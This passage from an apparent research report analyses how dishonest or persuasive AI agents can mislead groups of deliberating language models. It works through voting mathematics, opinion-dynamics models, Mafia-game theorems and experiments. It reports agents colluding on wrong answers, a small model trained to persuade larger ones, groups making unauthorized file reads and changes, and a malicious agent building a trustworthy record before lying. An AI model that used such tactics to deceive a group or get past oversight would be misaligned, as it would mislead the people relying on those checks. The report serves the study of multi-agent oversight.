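| 10% | 86.9% |
| 20% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 48.7% |

When *q* is 30%, the group does slightly worse than a coin toss. But deliberation is already pointless once *q* reaches about 8%, because the group is then less reliable than a single honest agent answering alone.

Extra malicious votes do much less damage than persuasion. With three malicious agents who persuade nobody, the group is right 88.6% of the time, and with four, 59.0% of the time. Two malicious agents who persuade 30% of their targets reduce the group's accuracy more than four who only vote.

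Taking away the malicious agents' votes would help but wouldn't solve the problem. If only the seven honest agents vote, their majority is right 99.7% of the time when nobody misleads them and 76.6% of the time when *q* is 30%. The two malicious votes matter more after persuasion because persuasion has made the vote close.

A capability gap affects the result through *q*, a rate that researchers have also measured in groups of language models. But *q* also depends on the listeners' ability, and in the example so far the honest agents never answer back. Suppose the malicious agents succeed 30% of the time, and the honest agents then persuade half of those who hold the wrong answer to switch to the right one. Each honest agent then votes correctly with probability 81.5%, and the group is right 87.7% of the time. So a persuasive minority does most harm when the others can't find or explain the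 flaw in its arguments.

Adding honest agents may help as well. With 99 honest agents and two malicious ones, the group is right about 99% of the time even if *q* is 30%, as long as each attempt at persuasion succeeds or fails independently. The jury theorem still favors the group because each honest agent votes correctly 63% of the time. If *q* exceeds 44%, however, an honest agent's chance of voting correctly drops below one half, and the theorem works against the group. At 50%, the group of nine is right about 15% of the time and the group of 101 about 11%.

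Independence is even harder to assume for persuasion than for ordinary mistakes, because an argument that fools one copy of a model may well fool all of them. In the extreme case, the malicious agents' argument persuades every honest agent 30% of the time and none of them the rest of the time. A group of nine is then right 68.2% of the time, compared with 48.7% if the agents are persuaded independently, but enlarging the group can no longer raise its success rate above 70%.

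### Talking for several rounds

The voting example treats persuasion as a single event, whereas agents in a group deliberation often exchange arguments several times. In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's opinion is a number, such as the probability it gives to "yes". In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including its own. If **p**(*t*) is the list of opinions after round *t*, then

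**p**(*t*) = **T** **p**(*t* − 1),

where each row of the table **T** holds the weights that one agent gives to the others and to itself. The weights in a row add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

Suppose one agent never changes its opinion, while the other eight start out agreeing with one another. If each of the eight gives the stubborn agent a weight of *w*, each round multiplies the gap between their opinion and its opinion by 1 − *w*. After *t* rounds, they have moved 1 − (1 − *w*)^*t* of the way to its view.

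| Weight given to the stubborn agent | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 0.11 (an equal share among nine) | 11% | 30% | 69% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 66% | 97% |

If the eight start 90% sure of the right answer and the stubborn agent gives it no chance, a weight of 0.3 brings them below 50% in the second round. At a weight of 0.05, this takes 12 rounds. One stubborn agent with a weight of 0.3 has the same effect as six with weights of 0.05 each.

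In the long run, the others adopt the stubborn agent's opinion if they give it any weight above zero, provided nobody else is equally stubborn. This seems absurd, because the stubborn agent has told them nothing new since the first round. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) examines when agents who average opinions in this way still learn the truth. In its account, the first round of averaging is sensible because an agent with only rough information should move towards the opinions of others, giving more weight to those whose information it thinks is more precise. The mistake is to reuse the same weights in the next round, as if an opinion the agent has already heard were new evidence.

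That reason for averaging also shows why a capability gap is dangerous in a discussion. A group is usually right to give more weight to a member who knows more, but if that member is malicious, the group gives the most weight to the agent trying to mislead it.

### When naive averaging finds the truth

In Golub and Jackson's model, each agent's initial opinion is the truth plus a random error with mean zero. Once the discussion settles, everyone holds the same opinion, which is a weighted average of the initial opinions. An agent's weight in this average is its influence. A large group ends up close to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Otherwise, that member's error never averages out.

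Influence depends on who listens to whom. Suppose a group of nine has one coordinator and eight ordinary members. Each ordinary member divides its attention equally between itself and the coordinator, who divides its attention equally among all nine. Golub and Jackson show that if every link is mutual and everyone splits attention equally, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of members it listens to. Counting itself, the coordinator listens to nine and each other member to two, so the coordinator has 36% of the influence and the others have 8% each. In a very large group with the same structure, the coordinator would still have about a third. Its opinion can therefore mislead any number of members, even though it listens to all of them and changes its mind as readily as they do.

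A few agents can have the same effect without a formal coordinator. Golub and Jackson prove that a group fails to learn the truth if a fixed number of members keep getting at least a minimum share of everyone else's attention, directly or through others, as the group grows. They also point out that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy. A group that agrees within two rounds may have found the truth quickly or just listened to one confident member.

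The theorem does not cover a large, coordinated minority. Suppose 20% of a very large group is malicious and all members have equal influence. No single agent has much influence, so the condition on influence holds. But the malicious agents' errors all point in the same direction and don't cancel out, which violates the assumption about starting opinions. The group's final opinion will be 20% of the way from the truth to whatever the malicious agents claimed at the start, even if they then compromise like everyone else.

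### How well averaging describes language models

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a common variation of DeGroot's model, agents average opinions as before in each round, then move part of the way back to their starting opinions. This prevents a stubborn agent from pulling the honest agents all the way to its own opinion. If the eight honest agents always give 20% weight to their starting opinions, a stubborn agent with a weight of 0.05 in the averaging step can pull them at most 17% of the way. With a weight of 0.3, the limit is 55%. However, this anchoring also makes an honest agent who starts out wrong harder to correct.

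Several 2026 papers compare these models with real discussions among language models. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to 10 rounds of discussion and also used the early rounds to predict the later ones. It describes the fit as faithful, although the agents' behaviour was not perfectly constant. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, found that the weights change with the question, so a group can do better than its members if the most competent agent has the most influence on each question. But the agents can't see competence directly, so Bause and colleagues examine possible proxies, such as how confident an agent is, how confident it seems to the others, and whether they agreed with it from the start. A malicious agent can fake confidence much more easily than competence.

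Even honest groups can go wrong in this way. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), each language model slightly distorted the strength of the opinions it passed on. When the agents averaged freely, the distortions added up until the group was confident in a wrong answer. Without the distortions, averaging would have left the group at 50%. Agents that held on to their first opinions strayed much less.

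*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) raises the more basic objection that opinions in both models can never leave the range the group started with. If everyone begins between 60% and 80% sure of an answer, averaging can't make anyone 90% or 40% sure, but a good argument can. The two models therefore can't represent a malicious agent that opens with a moderate view to win trust and then argues the group into a view nobody held at the start. They are useful for showing how the effects of attention and repetition accumulate, but they probably understate what a very persuasive agent could do.

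### A minority that knows its own members

Unaligned agents may also know who is on their side when the honest agents don't. *Mafia* (Braverman, Etesami and Mossel, 2008) analysed this advantage in the party game that Engels and colleagues later had language models play, in which players vote to remove someone each day and the mafia kills someone each night. In the paper's version, *M* of the *R* players are mafia and know who the other members are. Each vote reveals the removed player's role, and the citizens win if they get rid of the whole mafia.

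Without a reliable way to find the mafia, the citizens' best plan is to remove players at random. All players announce a number at the same moment, and the sum determines who is removed. One random number is enough to make the sum random, so the mafia can't steer the choice while citizens are in the majority. During the day, the mafia can do no better than to join in and behave exactly like citizens, and neither side gains anything by arguing.

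A surprisingly small mafia can win. Braverman and colleagues proved that the two sides have comparable chances when the number of mafia members, *M*, is of the order of √*R*, where *R* is the total number of players. In their simulations, the chances were even when *M* was about 0.643√*R*, which is six mafia members among 100 players, or 64 (less than 1%) among 10,000. Yao (2008) reached the same square-root rule by another method in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*. He also argued that the earlier theorem didn't establish the rule, but his counterexample uses bounds that change with *R*, which the theorem doesn't allow.

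Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, worked out the exact chances for small groups as well. If *w*(*n*, *m*) is the chance that *m* mafia members win among *n* players, then

*w*(*n*, *m*) = ((*n* − *m*)/*n*) *w*(*n* − 2, *m*) + (*m*/*n*) *w*(*n* − 2, *m* − 1),

because two players leave in each round and the vote catches a mafia member with probability *m*/*n*. The mafia has won once it is in the majority, and has lost once none of its members are left. For two mafia members among nine players, the formula gives a 70% chance of winning. Two malicious agents among nine who only vote, as in the earlier example, make the group go wrong less than 3% of the time.

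Adding more citizens doesn't always help them either. Migdał calculates that a single mafia member has a 37.5% chance of winning against three citizens but a 40.6% chance against eight, because the odds depend heavily on whether the number of players is odd or even.

Most of the mafia's power comes from the nights, when it removes a citizen without risk to itself. Braverman and colleagues conjectured that if only *d* out of every *r* rounds are votes, the mafia needs to be of the order of *R*^(*d*/*r*), where *R* is the number of players, and Yao offered a proof. With equal numbers of days and nights, this is the square root of *R*, or about 100 for 10,000 players. With three votes for every night, it is *R*^(3/4), or about 1,000.

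The square-root rule shouldn't be read as the number of unaligned agents that a deliberating group can tolerate, because agents in a deliberation can't usually remove one another. The nearest equivalent to a night in the game is probably an attack on an honest agent's credibility that makes the others stop listening to that agent. In one way, the game is easier for the honest side than a real deliberation, because the citizens learn whether they were right each time they vote someone out, while a group that ignores one of its members may never find out whether that member was lying.

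### What a detective changes

Some versions of Mafia include a detective, a citizen who can secretly check one player's role in each round. Braverman and colleagues proved that with even one detective, the square-root rule no longer holds, and the mafia needs to be a fixed share of the whole group to have a comparable chance of winning. If that share is very small, the mafia almost certainly loses, however large the group is.

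The obvious plan is for the detective to expose mafia members one by one. But the detective would probably be dead after finding about half of them, and the remaining half would still be too many for the citizens to beat by voting at random. The better plan uses the detective to find honest players:

1. The detective checks players at random, while the others vote at random.
2. After enough rounds, the detective sends every surviving player it has cleared an encrypted list of the cleared players, and asks the group to vote it out. Its removal proves that it really was the detective and that the list is genuine.
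3. The players on the list now know and trust one another, just as the mafia members do, and secretly coordinate their votes against everyone else.

A mafia member who claims to be the detective gains nothing, because the group votes out everyone who makes that claim. With enough detectives, the citizens can very probably beat even a mafia that makes up nearly half the group.

*How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) finds the best play for both sides when there is one mafia member and one detective. Cryptography lets every player send a signed message without revealing who sent it. The mafia member must pose as a citizen or as the detective. If it poses as the detective, the group sees two detectives and knows that everyone else is honest. If it poses as a citizen, the only message claiming to be from the detective must be genuine, and the real detective can guide the votes without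 revealing its identity. In a game of 101 players, this lowers the mafia member's chance of winning from about 12% to about 1%, if the pattern in Brand's calculations holds for groups of that size. The proof doesn't extend to larger mafias, in which one member could pose as a citizen and another as the detective.

In these theorems, the detective's checks are always right, which is a large assumption to make about AI agents. A more capable agent may be able to hide its aims from a weaker agent's checks, and the list of trusted members would then include an enemy. The theorems also assume that no player argues better than another. Without a detective, the mafia wins because of what it knows and what it can do at night, so it would do even better if it could also persuade the citizens not to vote at random.

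### The one-third rule for faulty computers

Computer scientists call a member of a group Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including by telling different members different things. The name comes from a story about generals who must agree on a plan of attack even though some of them are traitors. If messages are unsigned, the honest members can be sure of reaching agreement only when fewer than one third of the group is Byzantine. A group of nine can therefore tolerate two Byzantine members but not three.

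One dishonest computer can disrupt a group of three. If C tells A "yes" and tells B "no", B will truthfully report to A that C said "no". A can't tell whether C sent different messages or B is lying about what C said. With more honest members, A could compare enough reports to resolve the conflict. Unforgeable signatures also help, because B could show A the message that C signed. Brand's cryptographic tools, for example, need only an honest majority.

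When the share of faulty members is below the one-third limit, a suitable procedure guarantees that all honest members settle on the same answer, and that they keep their original answer if they all started with the same one. These guarantees hold however clever the faulty members are, because an honest computer follows fixed rules that don't depend on how convincing a message is. In the terms used earlier for debate, the computer faces a fixed threshold.

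But neither guarantee makes the group's answer true. In the nine-agent example, all seven honest agents start with the right answer only 47.8% of the time. Otherwise, they almost always disagree among themselves, and the procedure may settle on either answer. The group can instead use such a procedure to make sure that everyone sees the same nine votes, and then take the majority. This prevents the malicious agents from telling one colleague that they voted yes and another that they voted no. But the example already assumed that everyone sees the same votes, so the chance of a right answer still falls from 97.4% without persuasion to 48.7% when *q* is 30%.

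The one-third rule doesn't protect a group against persuasion, because persuasion changes what honest members believe before they vote. A persuaded agent follows the protocol and sincerely reports the wrong answer. If such an agent counted as faulty, the group of nine would reach its limit as soon as the two malicious agents persuaded one colleague. At a *q* of 30%, they persuade about two on average, which would make four of the nine faulty. The rule protects well against agents that lie about their votes, but a group can't use it to work out how many persuasive agents it can safely include.

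### Measuring alignment and capability separately

The nine-agent example treats an agent's aims and its skill at persuasion separately. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), Sourbut, Hammond and Wood mathematically justify a similar separation between alignment and capability. They study people, called principals, who each send an AI agent to act for them. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. A car may fail its passenger by taking the motorway because it values speed more than the passenger does, which is a failure of alignment, or because it can't work out which route is better, which is a failure of capability.

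They define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- *Individual alignment* is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- *Individual capability* is how close an agent comes to the best result it could get for itself, given what the others do.
- *Collective alignment* is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- *Collective capability* is how well the agents work together to improve their total result.

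Their first proposition is that any three of these can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value. An observer therefore cannot infer an agent's capability from its alignment unless there is another reason to expect the two to go together. One such reason is that developers tend to trust older, weaker models, but they can change how they choose agents.

Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose compared with the best outcome available to them. With *n* principals, it is

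*ŵ*⋆ − *ŵ* ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ *m̂*ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + *r*[(*w*₀ − *w*ε) + (1 − CC)(*w*⋆ − *w*₀)] + *R*.

The left side is the principals' average loss. The sum on the right adds up each agent's misalignment, 1 − IAᵢ, multiplied by *m̂*ᵢ, the strength of its principal's preferences. The term *w*₀ − *w*ε is the harm from individual mistakes, measured by the agents' own average payoff. The next term is the harm from poor teamwork, where CC is collective capability and *w*⋆ − *w*₀ is the most that teamwork could add. *K* and *r* are scaling factors, and *R* is a correction needed when some agents' preferences are stronger or weaker than their principals' and the agents also disagree with one another.

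Sourbut and colleagues also prove that even if every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal and makes no mistakes, the agents may get stuck in an outcome that is almost as bad as possible for everyone, because each does best by ignoring the others' interests. In other games, small mistakes by several agents can add up to the same result. When the researchers raised one measure of alignment or capability at a time in randomly generated games, the principals did better on average. Alignment mattered more than capability in their small example games.

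The theorem is less useful for deciding how dangerous a capable unaligned agent is. Making any agent more capable never raises the limit on the principals' loss, even if the agent is working against them. The limit still holds because its misalignment term allows for the worst case, but it is the same whether a malicious agent persuades nobody or 30% of its colleagues. The setting also differs from group deliberation because each agent has its own principal. Giving all nine principals the same preferences would bring it closer, but persuasion would still have to be modeled as one of the agents' possible actions.

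These quantities are also hard to measure in practice. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability, but their estimates use data on what each outcome was worth to the agents as well as to the principals, and a malicious agent would hide what outcomes are worth to it. Capability is hard to estimate because an observer sees only what the agents did, not how much better they could have done. If a malicious agent in the group of nine has argued honestly so far, its record doesn't show how many of the other eight it could mislead.

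## What happened when dishonest agents joined groups of language models?

Since 2024, researchers have tested groups of language models in which one or more members argue for a wrong answer. The groups usually follow a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023 to improve models' reasoning:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons, then answers again. The group may repeat this step.
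3. A rule turns the final answers into one group answer. The usual rule is a majority vote.

The dishonest agents in these studies are generally ordinary models assigned that role, so the results can't show how often a model would mislead the other models in its group without being told to.

The nine-agent example separated the effect of malicious votes from that of persuasion, but a fall in a group's accuracy combines both.

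### One dishonest agent among three

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which one of three agents, all copies of the same model, was dishonest. The agents answered each question three times, the first time alone, and then took a majority vote that included the dishonest agent. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. Accuracy was between 10 and nearly 40 percentage points lower than in groups of three honest agents.

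A fall of that size doesn't require any persuasion. If each honest agent is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then three honest agents reach a correct majority with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If one of the three is always wrong, both of the others must be right, which happens with probability *p*². When *p* is 80%, these probabilities are 89.6% and 64%. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that the group loses 25.6 points even if no agent changes its answer.

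The honest agents' own answers are better evidence of persuasion. The table shows how often these answers were right in the first and last rounds, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model used for all three agents | Honest agents right at first | Honest agents right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 26% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 49% | 35% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 53% | 40% |
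| GPT-4o | 74% | 73% |

The honest GPT-3.5 agents lost a net 44% of their right answers. This is a rough estimate of *q*, the chance of talking an honest agent out of the right answer, because the honest agents may also have misled or corrected each other. It is well above the 30% that made the group of nine worse than a coin toss.

GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, was hardly affected. Since its dishonest agent was also GPT-4o, greater ability seems to have helped the honest agents resist more than it helped the dishonest one persuade. Engels and colleagues saw something similar in Mafia, where villagers gained more from ability than the Mafia player did. But the dishonest GPT-4o sometimes gave the right answer, which helped the honest agents. On the general-knowledge questions, it did so 33% of the time in the first round and 16% in the last. This can't fully explain the result,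 because on the legal questions the dishonest agent was almost always wrong by the end and the honest agents still improved from 70% to 75%.

Amayuelas and colleagues let groups continue for up to nine rounds on the questions about misconceptions, but honest agents who had switched to the wrong answer didn't switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall, as one would expect when a single bad vote counts for less, but they lost about as much accuracy as smaller groups between the first round and the last. Warning the honest agents that someone might be trying to mislead them helped with some models and not with others.

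### Three colluders out of five

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave the dishonest agents a majority. In its main test, three of five agents colluded on the same wrong answer to factual questions. All five ran on GPT-4o, so the two sides were equally capable, apart from any advantage from working together. After one round of exchange, another copy of GPT-4o, called the orchestrator, read the five reports and chose the final answer.

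With dishonest agents in the group, the final answer was wrong on 28.30% of the tasks that the group got right without them. But only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer changed to a wrong one.

These figures are consistent because the group can go wrong without any honest member changing its mind. With three votes out of five, the colluders could have won every majority vote without persuading anybody. They won much less often because the orchestrator weighed the reports instead of counting them, and in about 72% of the tasks it sided with the minority or otherwise reached the right answer. The 28.30% therefore mainly measures how often the orchestrator accepted the colluders' answer, while the 3.26% measures how often they persuaded an honest member.

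Honest agents can also lose confidence without adopting the wrong answer. One question asked which film came first in a table of worldwide box-office earnings. Both honest agents correctly said *Avatar*, while the three colluders said *Avengers: Endgame*. After reading the colluders' reports and searching their documents again, one honest agent called the evidence inconclusive and the other called it ambiguous. The orchestrator chose *Endgame*, citing the agreement of three agents. The paper doesn't explain whether moving from a correct answer to an uncertain one counts as a change to a wrong answer, so 3.26% may understate the colluders' influence.

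The percentages match 15 wrong answers in 53 tasks, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 42%. Chance differences between two runs of the same task probably explain few of these wrong answers, because the answer turned wrong in only about 2% to 4% of tasks when the three dishonest agents pursued other goals, such as making the group use more computation.

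Liu and colleagues also varied the number of dishonest agents and how they worked together.

| Dishonest agents out of five | All defend the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.81% | 7.55% |
| 2 | 16.98% | 11.32% |
| 3 | 28.30% | 11.32% |

Each task accounts for about two percentage points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The gap between 28.30% and 11.32% is probably real and makes sense, because three agents that disagree with one another don't look like a majority. Three agents that told different things to different agents did less damage to the answers, at 5.66%. Three out of five is well over the one-third limit for Byzantine computers, but this group had an orchestrator that could be trusted. When the researchers made the orchestrator malicious, the answer was wrong every time.

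Honest agents with false information did more harm than agents that lied. In another test, three of the five agents were honest but had false documents in the collections they searched, and the final answer turned wrong on 60.38% of tasks. For a single agent with the same false documents, the figure was about 82%, so working in a group did help. The misinformed agents were probably harder for the orchestrator to dismiss than the colluders because they could cite documents. On one question, the orchestrator did notice that the false documents were unreliable, and it correctly named John Clauser as a winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics although three of the five agents said John Clarke.

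Replacing GPT-4o with newer models reduced the colluders' success rate from 28.30% to 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra. Here too, the honest agents, the dishonest agents and the orchestrator all changed together, so the drop could come from better judgement by the orchestrator, honest agents that were harder to sway, or dishonest agents that played their role less convincingly. The result is encouraging for groups of equally capable agents, but it doesn't show whether a GPT-6 Astra agent could deceive a group of GPT-4o agents.

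The groups were much worse at refusing actions than at rejecting false answers. When three dishonest agents wanted the group to read a file that the task didn't authorize, the group read it every time. When they wanted an unauthorized change, the group made it in 96% of tasks. Some of this was carelessness, since unauthorized reads or changes also occurred in 49% of tasks when the dishonest agents wanted only a wrong answer. In one case, the orchestrator saved its analysis to a file nobody had asked for. Still, a group that gives reliable answers isn't necessarily safe to trust with tools.

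### A small model that persuaded larger ones

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) put one insider, trained to persuade, among three honest agents that ran on a larger model. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 69% to 25%, even though the insider's vote didn't count. Training the honest agents to resist the insider brought their accuracy under attack back to 69%.

The insider's model had about 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, while each honest agent's had 9 billion. Yet on the rough measure used earlier, the insider made the honest agents lose 63% of their right answers. Without the special training, the same small model lowered accuracy only to 61%, so skill at persuasion can matter more than size. A developer who ranked the four agents by general ability would probably have put the insider last and worried about it least.

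These results don't show that one trained persuader is more dangerous than three colluders, because the experiments differed in several ways. Liu and colleagues' colluders had to convince an orchestrator, whereas Ju and colleagues' insider had to change the honest agents' own answers. The honest GPT-4o agents could search documents for evidence, while the honest agents in the other experiment had to answer difficult exam questions from what they already knew, and one of them had been set up to be easily influenced. The scores also have different starting points, because Liu and colleagues counted only tasks that the group normally got right, while Ju and colleagues counted every question. Neither team tested the same insider in both groups, which would settle the question.

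The defence might also work less well against a malicious agent that has had time to adapt to it. The honest agents learned to resist an earlier version of the insider, and Ju and colleagues didn't train a new one against the hardened group.

### Honest groups that talk themselves out of the truth

Groups can also reach wrong answers when every member is trying to help. A malicious agent can exploit whatever makes honest agents abandon correct answers.

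In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) mixed three models of clearly unequal strength. On a general-knowledge test, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.6%, and Mistral-7B scored 34.0%. Groups of three exchanged answers for two rounds and then voted. The table compares a vote on their first answers with a vote after the discussion.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School mathematics |
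|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
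| 1 of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. Two GPT agents lost at most 2.2 points when grouped with one weak member. Two Llama agents lost more, about 7 to 8 points, when they talked with a single weaker Mistral agent.

A group of one GPT agent and two Mistral agents would have scored 82.6% on general knowledge if it had adopted the GPT agent's answers. Voting on first answers gave only 65.8%, and discussion lowered the score to 58.8%, even though the GPT agent had every reason to share what it knew. Being much more capable than the other agents evidently isn't enough to persuade them. This is somewhat reassuring about malicious agents whose only advantage is knowledge, but it also means an honest agent that spots a lie may fail to convince the others.

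Wynn and colleagues found that when agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent agreed with that answer. Some agents kept their answers in the first round of discussion but gave them up in the second.

One possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs over correct ones. Models may treat other agents the same way. According to Wynn and colleagues, *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Binwei Yao et al., 2025) found that disagreement declined as discussions went on, and that groups in which this happened tended to perform worse. This is a correlation, and agents that learn from each other would also disagree less over time, so falling disagreement is a bad sign only if the agents are converging on the wrong answer.

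Wynn and colleagues tried to counter sycophancy by telling the agents that they would earn a point for each correct answer and should maximize their total. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. This is weak evidence that sycophancy didn't cause the switches, since telling a model about a reward doesn't change its habits the way training with that reward might.

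### When talking does help

Wu, Li and Li (2025) got much better results from discussion in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, which used logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents have to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Most groups had three agents, all honest, who discussed one character at a time and then voted on each character's role. A separate supervisor model broke ties.

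In puzzles with four characters, the share of agents with a completely correct solution rose from 35% before the discussion to 77% after it. With eight characters, it rose from 23% to 45%. Some of this improvement may have come from agents thinking about each character a second time, which they could have done without a discussion.

The results may differ from those of the previous experiment because some answers are easier for agents to check. Agents can test a proposed solution to a logic puzzle against the characters' statements. They can't test in the same way whether a product that doesn't last is better described as "wearing out" or "falling apart", one of the common-sense questions. Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups, including three made up of a single model, and their results fit this explanation. Discussion raised the scores of six groups on mathematics, three on general knowledge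 and none on common sense. In judged debate, too, weaker agents did best when they could check an argument step by step.

Even with checkable puzzles, stronger agents were much more likely to recover from a mistaken majority. Agents that began in a correct majority were still right after the discussion more than 97% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of the cases where it began in a wrong majority, and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams, but it did better in some others, so the low figure reflects its teammates as well as its own ability.

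Groups rarely corrected a wrong majority, but of all the changes that Wu and colleagues tracked, this one had the strongest association with a good final solution. Other things being equal, groups also did better if they started without a clear majority. Perhaps agents with no majority to follow pay more attention to the reasons.

Weaker agents benefited less from good arguments. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of the agents' arguments. In the eight-character puzzles, teammates who heard a highly rated argument from GPT-5 mini were right 80% of the time afterward, compared with 93% for those who heard one from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. This is probably because a strong agent's teammates are, on average, weaker than a weak agent's, and so less able to recognize a good argument. An honest agent trying to expose a clever lie to weaker teammates faces the same difficulty.

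### When a lone dissenter deserves belief

A group could avoid some of these failures by giving more weight to a capable member who disagrees. Suppose one agent in a group of three picks one option in a multiple-choice question and the other two agree on another. The dissenter is right with probability *s* on questions of this kind, and each of the others with probability *w*. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the odds that the dissenter is right rather than the pair are

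[*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *w*)/*w*]² / (*k* − 1),

where *k* is the number of options. The division by *k* − 1 is there because two agents who are both wrong will seldom choose the same wrong option by accident, so their agreement is evidence in their favour.

Given Wynn and colleagues' general-knowledge scores and four answer options per question, a GPT agent that disagrees with two Mistral agents is about six times as likely to be right as they are. When it disagrees with two Llama agents instead, the odds are about even.

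Agreement reached through discussion deserves less weight than independent agreement. If one of the Llama agents adopted the other's answer, the pair provides only one independent opinion, and the odds favour the GPT agent by nearly four to one. The same problem arises, in a milder form, when two copies of the same model share a blind spot. Anyone judging how much a majority is worth should therefore look at the answers the members gave before they talked.

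When strong agents started in a dissenting minority, the groups that Wu and colleagues studied agreed less during the discussion, but their final solutions were not measurably better or worse.

The formula gives capable members more weight, and any rule that does so can also help a malicious agent. The agent can build a good record by answering honestly until it has a reason to lie, so the group needs more than a good record to believe that a capable dissenter is honest.

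### Which experiments vary the capability gap?

The five experiments differ in whether they change the gap between members or something else.

| Experiment | Members | Relative strength | Who decides | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 2 honest, 1 dishonest | Same model | Majority of all three | The model that everyone shares |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 4 honest, 1 to 3 dishonest | Same model | Orchestrator | The number of dishonest agents, and the shared model |
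| Ju and colleagues | 3 honest, 1 dishonest | Dishonest agent on a smaller model | Majority of the honest agents | The dishonest agent's training |
| Wynn and colleagues | 3 honest | Equal or mixed | Majority of all three | Which models are in the group |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 or 4 honest | Equal or mixed | Majority, with a supervisor for ties | Which models are in the group, and the rules of discussion |

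Wynn et al. and Wu et al. vary the members' strength directly, but their models also come from different companies and may differ in stubbornness or style. Wu et al. found that larger teams did better, but they had enlarged the team by adding their strongest agent, so team size is confounded with strength. Neither experiment includes an agent that tries to make the group fail.

Ju and colleagues come closest to isolating a single capability in a dishonest agent, because they compare the same small model with and without persuasion training. Their experiment doesn't measure the effect of general ability. The first two experiments in the table can't measure it either, because using a better model strengthens both sides and leaves the capability gap at zero.

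None of the five studies tests a dishonest agent against a group of honest agents that are weaker in every respect. A developer who uses several older, trusted models to check a new one would face that situation. Like the lone GPT agent, the new model would know more than the others in its group, and it might also be as persuasive as the trained insider.

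## What can make up for a capability gap?

A developer who uses several older models to check a new one can try to close the capability gap or reduce its effects. This report has already described some ways to do this, such as choosing a critic stronger than the proposer, using prover-estimator debate, approaching the new model in small steps through nested oversight, and training honest agents to resist persuasion. The developer can also change the rules of the debate, the weight of each vote, or the mix of agents.

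### Changing the rules of the debate

Irving and colleagues proposed several variants of their debate game, some of which only correct for speaking order. The judge can read two debates with the order swapped and decide who did better overall, which doubles the reading. Or the judge can adapt *komi* from Go, the 6.5 extra points given to the second player to make up for moving second.

A developer might try to extend *komi* into a handicap for ability. If the new model were 400 Elo points better at debating than the older one, the judge could require it to win by a wide margin. But Irving and colleagues didn't know how to get such fine-grained scores from human judges, and a model could keep its handicap small by deliberately losing earlier debates. A handicap also can't supply an objection that the older model fails to find, so the judge can only guess how much to distrust an argument that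 looks sound.

Another variant helps with gaps in knowledge by letting each debater see the other's activations from earlier turns (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output). If Alice knew about expedited passports when she said that the traveller's passport wouldn't arrive in time, Bob could find that knowledge in her activations. Irving and colleagues expect this to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". It would also give Christiano's team B much of the access to team A's thinking that he wanted. But it works best for copies of one model, which represent information in the same way and have no capability gap. An older model would have to learn to read a newer one's activations, and might lack some of the concepts in them. It would then have to convince a judge who can't read them at all.

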